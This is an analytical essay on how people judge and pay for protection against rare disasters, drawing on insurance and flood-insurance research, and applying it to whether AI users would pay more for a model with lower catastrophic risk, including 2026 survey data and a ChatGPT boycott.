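Fifty rounds is not enough time to learn about a 1% risk. Someone who faces an independent 1% chance of a loss in each round has about a 60% chance of getting through all 50 without one, so people who bid nothing will usually see their choice confirmed.

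A split like this makes averages misleading. If nine people bid nothing and a tenth bids $4, the average is 40 cents, which equals the expected loss, even though none of the ten bid close to that.

Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found the same two kinds of people when the stakes were larger and the probabilities much smaller. Many subjects would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Fewer subjects refused to pay when they had only vague information about the probability of a loss than when they knew it exactly, and the rest offered more.

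When the experimenters multiplied the vague probability by 1,000, payments barely changed. Subjects' level of worry predicted what they paid much better than their own estimates of the probability did. Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas had reported earlier, in *Low-probability insurance decisions* (2002), that concern, rather than judgments of probability, separated the people who paid nothing from those who paid far too much.

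Experts' estimates of the danger from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty, so customers have only vague information too. If they behave like Schade's subjects, the vagueness will make more of them willing to pay something for a safer model, but they will pay about the same whether the risk it removes is one in a thousand or one in a million.

Ganderton and colleagues (2000) did not find this split in *Buying insurance for disaster-type risks*. The experimental method may affect whether it appears. McClelland and colleagues asked for bids, which show how much each person would pay. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout offered insurance at a fixed price, so a person who would have paid ten times that price gave the same answer as one who would barely have paid it. People could split in the same way over a rare danger from AI, but we can't assume that they will.

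### When fear crowds out the odds

People are bad at telling small probabilities apart even when they are calm. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, people would pay about the same for insurance against a risk of 1 in 100,000 as against a risk of 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of the risks, and comparisons can make such numbers easier to judge. But in a study of serious road injuries, people offered only 20% more for a risk reduction that was three times as large (12 in 100,000 rather than 4 in 100,000).

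Sunstein argues that strong emotion makes people worse at judging small chances of disaster. When people can picture a terrible outcome, they focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect.

His clearest evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine taking part in a study that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. For some, the bad outcome was losing $20. For others, it was a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". The median answers were:

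| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the outcome was almost certain, people would pay less to avoid the shock than to avoid losing $20, so they did not think the shock was worse. Yet they would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of the shock as to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20. Raising the chance of a shock from 1% to 99% increased what they would pay by less than half.

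Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. For half of them the risk was 1 in 100,000, and for the others it was 1 in a million. Some students read a plain description of the cancer, and others read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful". On average, the students facing the larger risk offered 173% more than the others after the plain description ($194 against $71), but only 81% more after the gruesome one ($241 against $133).

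The difference between those two increases was not statistically significant, so the Chicago experiment is weak evidence for the role of emotion. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, repeated the experiment at Harvard. With the plain description, the larger risk raised the average offer from $59 to $241. With the gruesome one, it raised the offer only from $211 to $250. The groups were small (13 to 19 students where the paper gives a number), but the pattern matched Sunstein's prediction. In both experiments, even students who read the plain description offered far less than ten times as much for a risk ten times as large.

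Researchers use "probability neglect" in different ways. Sunstein applies it mainly to overreaction, but also to people who sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe" and forget about the ones they consider safe. Some flood insurance researchers use it for people who treat the risk as zero. Calling that a threshold effect is clearer, because it leads people to buy too little protection, whereas a vivid fear of a small risk leads them to buy too much.

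Neither error helps a company that has halved its model's risk. A subscriber who ignores a risk as small as model A's 0.2% treats A and B as equally safe and buys A because it is cheaper. A frightened subscriber may see that both products could end in disaster.

People will pay disproportionately more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it. Kunreuther and Pauly cite a survey about an insect spray that cost $10 a bottle and sometimes poisoned its users. People would pay about $2 extra for a spray with half the risk and $8 extra for one with no risk, although eliminating the risk prevents only twice as many poisonings as halving it. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) found that if an insurance policy has a 1% chance of not paying a claim, people want more than 20% off the premium. Similarly, an AI company that offers a model with half the usual risk can charge only a little extra for it. The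 company could earn far more by promising complete safety, but no developer can honestly do that.

Fear also makes people lean towards the worst estimate they hear. Sunstein describes an experiment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi in which government and industry gave conflicting accounts of a danger. People put more weight on the more alarming account, whichever side it came from. In the public argument about AI, one expert puts the chance of disaster at 99.9% and another calls the idea implausible. The same tendency would lead people to give more weight to the first expert, but it would not make them better at comparing two models.

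### Reading the odds and living with them

The best-known theory of how people handle risk predicts that they will take rare disasters too seriously. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people act on "decision weights" instead of probabilities, and small probabilities get too much weight. This would explain why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices about losses:

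weight = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1 ÷ 0.69),

where p is the probability. A 1% chance gets a weight of about 4%, and a 0.1% chance gets a weight of about 0.8%. The exaggeration is therefore fourfold in one case and eightfold in the other.

The theory also holds that a loss ten times as large feels less than ten times as bad, which makes insurance against big losses less attractive. But with the 1992 figures, the exaggerated probabilities matter more. Those figures imply that a player with Slovic's urns would pay up to 4.4 points to insure against the 1-in-1,000 loss and almost exactly one point to insure against the 1-in-4 loss. Theil's students and the subjects of Laury, McInnes and Swarthout also preferred to insure against rarer, larger losses, while Slovic's players showed the opposite preference.

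Kahneman and Tversky were less sure how people treat probabilities very close to zero. They wrote in 1979 that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight, which fits the split bids that McClelland and colleagues later found.

Prospect theory describes average behaviour better than it predicts what any one person will do. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2012) found that it fits one real decision, the choice of an insurance deductible. But *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor, 2019) measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people and tried to use them to predict those people's insurance choices. Prospect theory did poorly, as did the 16 other models tested.

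People who learn about a risk from experience make the opposite mistake. Hertwig and colleagues (2004) had subjects draw sample outcomes from two options, without telling them the odds, and then make one choice for real money. The subjects acted as though rare outcomes were less likely than they were. The psychologists Greg Barron and Ido Erev found the same when people chose repeatedly and saw the result each time. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap.

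Small samples are part of the reason. Someone who tries an option 20 times, with a 1-in-100 chance of disaster each time, has an 82% chance of never seeing a disaster and may reasonably conclude that the option is safe.

Telling people the odds does not solve the problem. In *Self-protection against repeated low probability risks*, Shafran (2011) gave subjects full information about a risk before they made a long series of choices about whether to protect themselves. Most still reacted to the outcomes of earlier rounds. Subjects protected themselves less often against a rare large loss than against a common small one with the same expected value. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) also cites evidence that people ignore stated probabilities when they make repeated decisions and see the results.

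This may explain why the farm game produced the same result as Slovic's urns while later experiments did not. The farmers made choices year after year and saw the results, so they could draw on experience. Theil's students and the subjects of Laury, McInnes and Swarthout read the odds and decided before seeing any losses. This doesn't explain the urn results, because those players also read the odds, so the way Slovic and colleagues presented the problem probably mattered too.

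Chatbot users resemble Shafran's subjects more than Theil's. They may have read that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they also use it every day without seeing one. Someone who uses model A for ten years, at a risk of 0.2% a year, has a 98% chance of seeing no catastrophe, compared with 99% for model B, at 0.1% a year. Even after a decade, users would have almost no evidence from experience about which model is safer, and they couldn't learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

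The gap suggests that people will take the danger most seriously when they first read about it, and less seriously each time they renew a subscription without incident. A company that wants to sell a safer model would do best to reach customers before they get used to a riskier one.

### A market with two kinds of customer

Suppose the ten million subscribers choosing between models A and B split the way McClelland's subjects did. Two million are worried and would pay up to $500 a year extra for B, while the other eight million would pay nothing extra. The average is $100 a year, exactly the premium that would price in the difference in risk, so an economist who looked only at the average would conclude that the market works.

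If B's maker charges an extra $100, only the two million worried customers buy. The company collects $200 million, which does not cover the $300 million a year it spends on safety. Charging $500 brings in $1 billion from the same people. But at either price, eight million people keep using A. If every subscriber contributes equally to the danger, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 0.2% to 0.18%, instead of to 0.1%. That reduction is worth $200 million a year, so at the higher price the worried customers pay five times what it is worth.

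Buyers might respond to their fear rather than to the numbers, in which case they would pay $500 as readily for a model that is 10% safer as for one that is 50% safer. B's maker could then drop the most expensive part of its safety work and keep the savings.

It would also have a reason to keep its customers frightened, because worry predicts payment better than beliefs about probability do. A's maker would want to calm them, which is difficult. Sunstein reports that people become more concerned when they discuss a small risk, even if most of what they hear is trustworthy reassurance, and suggests that changing the subject may work better.

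Sunstein is more hopeful about markets than about individuals. Most shoppers don't know whether an item is priced 20% too high or too low, but enough of them buy cheaper alternatives to keep prices in line. Similarly, a few careful buyers might make sellers take small risks seriously. He notes that car prices reflect differences in safety.

This could work for AI if the safer model cost no more than the other. Suppose A and B both cost $20 a month, and the eight million unworried customers divide evenly between them. The two million worried customers all choose B, which then has six million subscribers to A's four million. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 0.14%, much lower than when B was an expensive product for a minority. Compared with an even split of the market, B's maker gains a million customers, who bring in $240 million a year. That is almost enough to pay for the safety work,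 and a larger group of worried customers or a cheaper safety method would make up the difference.

Consumer choice rewards the safer model only if the worried customers keep buying AI. Sunstein and Zeckhauser warn that fear can lead people to drive instead of fly, even though driving is much more dangerous. Someone frightened of AI may likewise cancel every subscription instead of choosing the safer model. If all two million worried customers did that, A and B would split the remaining eight million evenly, and B's maker would earn nothing extra for being safer.

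## Why do people buy disaster insurance late and drop it early?

Homeowners on a flood plain face the same kind of choice as the people in the experiments, but their houses are at risk. Ordinary home insurance in the United States covers fire and wind but not floods. Since 1968 the federal National Flood Insurance Program has offered one-year flood policies. Private companies sell them, but the government sets the prices and bears the losses. The program's records cover tens of millions of policies, so economists can see when people buy insurance and when they drop it.

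### Most people at risk have no cover

In 2019, only 3.9% of homes in the continental United States had a federal flood policy, according to Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021). Many of the homes without one are far from water, but *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (2024) cites estimates that more than two-thirds of properties exposed to flooding are uninsured. *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023) reports that 17% of homeowners in the area devastated by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance, as did an estimated 15% of those who suffered damage from Hurricane Florence in 2018.

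Price does not explain why people buy disaster insurance late and drop it early. In *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, Wagner (2022) studied high-risk flood zones in 20 states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Premiums there were only about two-thirds of expected payouts. Yet fewer than 60% of homeowners bought a policy, although the law requires anyone in these zones with a federally backed mortgage to have one. Wagner estimates that only about half of homeowners would pay a price equal to their own expected payout. In standard theory, anyone who dislikes risk would pay more than that.

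Even people who have been flooded many times can drop their insurance. Collier, Huber and colleagues (2019) followed the owners of repeatedly flooded properties, which account for 1% of policies but 25–30% of claims. About a quarter of these owners stopped insuring when Congress began to phase out their subsidies, even though their premiums were only rising towards a fair price.

Some people never weigh the price of disaster insurance. In the 1970s Howard Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes, and published the results in 1978. Kunreuther and Pauly (2005), in *Insurance Decision-Making and Market Behavior*, recall that 60% of the uninsured owners did not know they could insure their house against such damage. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, report that insured owners rated somebody else having bought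 insurance as their most important reason for buying it, and that many knew little about the cost or the risk.

### Demand rises after a flood and then fades

Residents learn very little from a flood that they could not already have looked up. Most American communities have decades of flood records and a public map of the danger zones. The federal flood insurance programme also does not raise a homeowner's premium after a flood. If people had already weighed the risk, one more flood should hardly affect sales.

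*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) tracked flood insurance purchases after large floods across the United States. In the year of a flood, the number of policies per person in the affected communities rose by 8%. It peaked the following year at 9% above its old level, then declined until the effect disappeared after nine years. The cycle repeated when another flood hit the same place. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014) describes a similar short-lived rise after floods in Georgia, using data from 1978 to 2010.

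The 9% increase is relative to existing sales, so in a town where 20 households in 100 have cover, roughly two more in every 100 buy it. Most people who were uninsured before the flood remain uninsured.

Seeing a flood on television also leads people to buy insurance. Communities that stayed dry but shared a TV market with a flooded one increased their purchases by about a third as much as the flooded community did. Gallagher found that they reacted just as strongly when the flooded community had a very different flood history, which would make its flood a poor guide to their own risk. Floods that did little damage raised sales as much as floods that did a lot.

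Gallagher then simulated residents who use the full record of floods back to 1958. Their beliefs moved too little to produce the observed jump, because one more flood barely changes the average over a long record. Suppose a town has flooded in 10 of the past 50 years. A resident who knows that record puts the yearly risk at 20%. Another flood raises the estimate to 11 in 51, or about 22%, and five dry years then lower it to just under 20%. A newcomer who knows only the last five years, with one flood in them, also starts at 20%. The same flood raises the newcomer's estimate to 2 in 6, or 33%, and five dry years then lower it to 18%.

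Real homeowners behave like the newcomer. Some may be newcomers, and others may have forgotten the older floods. Gallagher could not fully separate these two explanations. Sales fell back faster in growing towns, as one would expect if new arrivals matter, but they did not jump more in counties with more people moving in.

### Half of new policies lapse within four years

Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, tracked every new federal policy from 2001 to 2009. Depending on the year of purchase, it took between two and four years for half of the new policies to lapse:

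| Year of purchase | New policies | Still in force after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 841,000 | 73% | 49% | 39% | 29% |
| 2004 | 986,000 | 78% | 65% | 55% | 38% |
| 2006 | 1,299,000 | 73% | 59% | 48% | not yet known |

By 2009 only 20% of the 2001 policies were left. The 2006 row covers people who bought after Hurricane Katrina and the other 2005 storms, when the total number of policies rose 14.3% in a year instead of the usual 0–4%. They dropped their cover a little faster than people who had bought two years earlier.

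Some policies lapse for reasons other than a change of mind. A policy ends when its owner moves house, and a switch to another insurer also counts as a lapse in the data. In national surveys, 15.6% of people had moved within the past year. If policyholders moved at that rate, 71% of the 2001 policies would have survived for two years and 26% for eight years. The actual figures were 49% and 20%. Moving therefore can't explain how quickly people leave at the start. It could explain much of the long-run decline, though the surveys include renters, who move more often than owners.

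Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found no significant difference between high-risk and low-risk zones in how long people kept flood insurance. However, Resources for the Future's *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* finds that the longest-held policies tend to be in the riskiest zones, where lenders must also require cover.

### A year without a claim looks like money wasted

A flood policy nearly always looks like a mistake in hindsight, because most years pass without a flood. People who think of insurance as an investment, as many in the early experiments did, will see that they have paid several premiums and gotten nothing back.

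Claims records support this explanation. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that people whose first-year claim was under 10% of the policy's limit kept their insurance longer than people with no claim, perhaps because they had seen it pay out. People with first-year claims above 75% of the limit dropped their insurance sooner. Some had probably lost the house or left the area. Others may have thought, like residents Kunreuther and colleagues report hearing, that the "100 year flood" had just happened, so another was not due for a while.

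Myopia adds to the problem, because buyers who judge protection over too short a period ignore benefits that arrive later. Suppose storm shutters cost $10,000 and prevent an average of $1,000 of damage a year. They pay for themselves in ten years, but a homeowner who looks only three years ahead counts $3,000 of benefit and doesn't buy them. With insurance, yearly renewal encourages owners to look just one year ahead, and in any one year the policy will most likely pay nothing.

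Emotion can also change a decision when the facts have not changed. *Behavioral Economics of Multiperiod Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2018) describes an experiment in which subjects decided each round whether to insure a house against hurricanes, knowing that the odds and the premium would stay the same. Among uninsured subjects who suffered a loss, those who felt very bad about it were more likely to buy insurance for the next round than those who did not. Regret fades, which may be one reason why demand for insurance later falls.

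### A narrow escape can teach the wrong lesson

A hurricane that turns away at the last moment does no damage, but it shows that a disaster was possible. Researchers call this a near-miss, an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not.

A near-miss can make people less likely to protect themselves, according to *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* summarises the two experiments, in which professional risk experts made the same mistake as members of the public. In one, people who had come through an earlier flood danger unharmed chose less flood insurance than people with no such experience, and some chose none. In the other, people who had escaped by chance before were less willing to evacuate ahead of a hurricane.

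How a near miss affects people's caution depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see it as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger and take more risks, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, varied the details of an earlier hurricane scare. Subjects who read about an escape without harm took less protective action than subjects who did not read about an earlier scare. An account that included some striking bad news did not have this effect. Reading about the harmless escape made people more optimistic in general, which partly explained their choice.

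These experiments used imaginary storms, and evidence from real ones is weaker. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues interviewed 871 Floridians in 2019 while the powerful hurricane was heading towards them, and 255 of them again months after it had missed. Those 255 said they were less worried about flooding than during the threat. But people would relax after any storm had passed, and nobody had measured their worry before Dorian, so the survey can't show whether worry fell below its usual level.

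In 1996, many South Carolinians fled Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. A field study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, recounted in Crisis Response Journal, found that this false alarm played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave again when Hurricane Fran threatened later that year. Evacuating for Bertha may have kept them aware of the danger. A near-miss does not reliably make people either careless or careful.

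### Could there be a simpler explanation?

People might have good reasons for going without insurance, such as being unable to afford it or expecting the government to rescue them. Uninsured owners would pay less for insurance than they could expect to receive from it, and Wagner tested how much of that gap each of several such reasons could explain.

Tight budgets matter for some households. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues note that people living from payday to payday may have to choose between flood insurance and new tyres. But incomes in high-risk flood zones are generally above average, because people pay to live by the sea, and premiums are about 1% of the median household's income. Sales also rise after floods, when many households have less money to spare. Wagner's estimates imply that a 10% price increase would reduce the number of buyers by only about 2.5%.

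Government relief is too small to explain much of the low demand for disaster insurance. The average federal grant to a household after Hurricane Harvey was $4,400, while the average flood insurance payout was $117,000. To explain all of the low demand, the average grant would have to be about $54,000, far above the legal maximum of $33,000. Homeowners don't seem to overestimate federal help either, since surveys find that they expect it to cover about 10% of damage, which is roughly what it covers.

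Hassle might deter a first purchase, but renewing takes only a cheque or an online payment, and people still let policies lapse.

Distrust of insurers is harder to dismiss as an explanation, and Wagner does not test it. Some homeowners have reason to distrust them. Kunreuther and Pauly note that after Katrina, people in Mississippi alleged that agents had led them to believe their ordinary policies covered flooding. Insurers bear none of the losses on federal flood policies, so they have little to gain by refusing a claim, but many customers may not know that. Distrust could even explain why people buy late, if they begin to trust insurers once they see their neighbours receive a payout.

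The remaining explanation is wrong beliefs about the risk, which Wagner considers a plausible and important part of the answer. In one survey, about 40% of residents in high-risk zones said they were "not at all worried" about flooding in the next decade. Between 60% and 70% of coastal homeowners put their risk below the official estimate. Some people may doubt that the danger is growing. *Climate deniers shun flood insurance, Federal Reserve economists say* (Rahim, 2025) reports on a study that links climate denial to going uninsured, though other experts dispute it.

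Homeowners respond to differences in risk that they can see. Building rules require newer houses in high-risk zones to stand above the expected flood level, and on average they are raised about ten feet. At the same price, owners of these houses are about 25% less likely to insure than owners of older ones, and they cost the flood insurance programme 31% less. Homeowners seem to have more trouble responding to dangers that have left no visible mark.

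When Wagner leaves Hurricane Katrina out of the figures, premiums and payouts are about equal on average. Homeowners who ignore catastrophes on that scale would therefore see no bargain, which alone could explain about 45% of the gap. Katrina may also explain why Gallagher calls the same insurance overpriced for most buyers. The programme charges them 30–40% more than its own forecast of their damage, while Wagner counted actual payouts over 17 years that happened to include Katrina. Nearly all of the case for paying extra for a safer AI model rests on an event that has never happened, which customers will find even easier to ignore.

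### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Flood insurance pays the policyholder after a loss but does not prevent the flood, whereas a safer AI model pays no one but lowers the chance of a loss that everyone would share.

Strengthening a house is therefore a closer comparison than insuring it, and people do it even less. In May 2006, nine months after Katrina, a survey of 1,100 adults on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts found that 83% had done nothing to fortify their homes. Cost may explain some of this, since raising an existing house can cost $15,000 to $150,000. But a hurricane survival kit is cheap, and 68% did not have one.

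A stronger house mainly protects the people who live in it, and flood insurance pays the policyholder, with an average claim of about $60,000 in Wagner's data. A selfish chatbot subscriber gains only a fraction of a cent by switching to a safer model. If four in ten homeowners turn down a subsidised policy that protects their own house, few people will buy safer chatbots out of self-interest.

Other differences suggest that people may be more willing to pay for safer AI than for flood insurance. Some customers might choose a safer model to protect strangers, which is rarely why people buy flood insurance. A flood policy ends unless the owner pays again, but most software subscriptions renew automatically, so a customer who picks the safer model once may stay with it out of inertia. The extra cost could also be lower. The average flood premium was $593 a year in 2010, while the premium that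 would fully price in the difference between models A and B is $100.

Success is harder to recognise with prevention than with insurance. Kunreuther and colleagues describe a simulation in which people could spend money to protect buildings from earthquakes. When the protection didn't work, they saw the damage, concluded that they had spent too little, and spent more. People whose protection worked saw little damage, decided that earthquakes were not very dangerous, and spent too little. Customers of an AI company that prevented a catastrophe could easily conclude that AI was not very dangerous either. They would not get the occasional small payout that persuades some homeowners to keep their insurance.

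Homeowners also get repeated reminders of the risk. The typical American county had three major floods between 1990 and 2007, so many places flooded again before the last flood's effect on insurance buying had worn off. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no customers to learn from it, so they can learn only from smaller incidents.

Gallagher's results suggest that a small incident could move the market about as much as a large one if it gets on television, and that customers would react to the coverage whether or not the incident involved misalignment. The effect might be too small to matter. In the market with two million worried customers, a $100 premium brings model B's maker $200 million a year towards safety work that costs $300 million. If an incident increased the number of buyers by 9%, as a flood does, the company would collect $218 million at the peak and less each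 year after that.

An incident that ended without harm might not help B's maker at all. The company whose model caused it could present it as proof that the safeguards worked, and customers who believed this would see the incident as a disaster that was avoided.

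## Do AI users reward safer models?

No published study appears to measure what AI users would pay for a model with a lower chance of causing a catastrophe. The large sums in Jones and in Growiec and Prettner come from economic theory and official values of a life, not from asking users.

In October 2026, 64% of Americans polled said that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a poll that CBS News described a few weeks earlier in *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But people who hold either opinion can still choose the cheapest chatbot when they subscribe.

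The closest evidence is about other things users might pay for, such as privacy, and about what users did in 2026 when the news gave them reasons to prefer one AI company to another.

### What users say privacy is worth

The most detailed figures come from *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants, and weighted their answers to match the country's AI users by age and education. In each of six rounds, respondents chose between two hypothetical subscription plans or turned both down. The plans differed in monthly price, whether human reviewers read the user's conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

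Because Zou varied the price and the three features independently, the choices show how much each one mattered. A feature's value in dollars is

effect of the feature on a plan's appeal ÷ effect of a one-dollar price cut.

If banning human review makes a plan as much more attractive as a price cut of $11.20 would, then banning human review is worth $11.20. The results were:

| What the plan offered | Value per month | Share of choices in which it was the main reason |
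|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| A better price | – | 38% |

Respondents valued privacy more when the task was more sensitive. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 a month to them for an ordinary task and $15.24 for a highly sensitive one. The value of avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35.

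A premium of $8.33 a month would fully price in the difference in risk between models A and B. These users valued keeping their conversations private from other people at more than that, so AI users can imagine paying this much.

The survey did not include safety among the features, however, and privacy is easier to sell because the buyer gets all of the benefit. The plans also stated exactly what they offered, so respondents did not have to judge whether a one-in-a-thousand risk was worth worrying about or whether one subscription could change it.

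The dollar values are also probably too high. Respondents spent no money, and Zou warns that the figures are not market prices. Each extra dollar on a plan's monthly price made people about one percentage point less likely to choose it. At that rate, about 42% of people would choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical plans when it cost $8.33 more a month, or $100 more a year. Real customers would not pay that much extra for nothing, so many respondents probably gave the price little attention. The study therefore underestimates the effect of a one-dollar price change. Zou divides by that effect to get the dollar values, so every feature looks more valuable than it is.

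Respondents' past behavior is another reason for caution. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

Ignorance may explain part of the gap. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trained on their conversations. Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had taken, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats. Among people with the same level of concern, those who knew the training policy had taken an average of 0.34 more measures than those who did not. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures.

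Zou concludes that people fail to protect their privacy because they lack information rather than because they don't care. This may underestimate indifference, because people who already want to protect themselves have more reason to look up the policy. But if Zou is right, telling customers which model is safer could influence their choices more than frightening them would.

Greater trust did not lead to a larger market share either. Among respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT by trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher, and Claude ranked above Google's Gemini by 66% to 34%. Yet only 7% used Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini.

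Many people had never tried Claude. In Zou's survey, 41% of those who knew of Claude but did not use it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may have increased users' trust in it, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Benefits to the buyer and benefits to everyone else

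People can price an AI risk sensibly when they would bear the loss themselves. In an experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the optimal amount under economic theory. In theory, people who chose the personalised AI service should have bid less than those who avoided it. Instead they bid more, and on average they offered more than the label was worth.

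This is the most encouraging result here for the idea that buyers will pay for safer AI, but the word "guaranteeing" may explain much of it. The label was a promise that no leak would happen, and the researchers suggest that real certificates may not send such a strong signal. As with the insect spray, people may have been paying for complete safety, which a developer can perhaps promise for customers' data but not for catastrophic risk.

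In *Consumers are willing to pay a price* (2022), more than 1,000 Germans chose between imaginary personal AI assistants with different features and prices. They hardly cared about lower energy use, which mostly benefits other people. They did value explainability, the assistant's ability to show why it gave an answer, but even a small extra cost cancelled out its appeal.

An explanation helps the person who reads it, while nearly all the benefit of saving energy goes to other people. The benefit of a safer model also goes mostly to other people, so the Germans' indifference to saving energy is weak evidence that users won't reward safer models. The study appeared in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and respondents may have thought that a personal assistant uses too little electricity to matter. They might have cared more about a danger to human lives.

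### The ChatGPT boycott

A dispute over military AI gave users a reason to switch chatbots. Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards on the American military's use of Claude. It lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February 2026, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

*Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI took Anthropic's place in a deal worth up to $200 million. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) puts the campaign's support at more than 1.5 million people. The campaign itself counted about 2.5 million pledges to unsubscribe, according to Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*. Neither figure measures how many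 people actually cancelled.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published by the app analytics company Sensor Tower, gives estimates for the first few days. Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295% more often on Saturday than on Friday, and one-star reviews rose almost ninefold. Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store, and on 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

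These percentages sound dramatic partly because few people delete an app on a normal day. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were down only 2% on the previous week, though visits to its website on the Sunday were down 17%. Claude's daily users in the United States grew by about 27% over three days. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by about 60% in two days, so some of the newcomers were paying.

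ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If one in 60 ChatGPT users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have doubled, while ChatGPT's would have shrunk by less than 2%. A small company that users see as more principled can therefore gain a lot from a boycott that barely affects its large rival.

The financial threat to OpenAI was still worth taking seriously. Zou found that a quarter of ChatGPT's users paid for it themselves. If the same share of the 2.5 million people who pledged to leave had been paying $20 a month, and all of them had left, OpenAI would have lost $150 million a year, which is not far from the maximum value of the whole contract. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because some people who pledged to leave will have stayed and new customers will have replaced some of those who left.

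### Did the effect last?

Similarweb estimates that monthly visits to Claude's site rose from 203 million in January 2026 to 824 million in April (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). From May to August, the monthly total stayed between 947 and 969 million. The share of new users who were still visiting after six months rose from 25% to 45%.

Spending grew even faster. 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives estimates from the data company AppMagic. Claude's mobile app revenue rose from $7.5 million in January to $97.2 million in July. ChatGPT's rose by 28% over the same period, to $312.2 million.

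The boycott doesn't account for all of Claude's growth. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February, before OpenAI announced its deal. Long after the boycott, Claude's share of visits to AI websites rose from 6.0% to 8.9% in the month to late May, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. New models and Claude's popularity with programmers probably explain much of the increase. In Zou's survey, people used Claude for a third of their coding tasks.

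ChatGPT's website traffic also rose steadily over the year, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity*, and ChatGPT still received more visits than the other three assistants combined.

*New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, summarises an analysis of mobile app use from May 2023 to December 2025 by researchers at Maryland and two other universities. Every major model launch coincided with growth across the whole market, and the researchers found little evidence that one assistant gained at another's expense.

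The data end two months before the boycott, but Daniel McCarthy, one of the researchers, later said the boycott fitted the same pattern. Just after it, OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" while Anthropic's "went way up". McCarthy thinks this happened because the row drew new attention to AI assistants in general.

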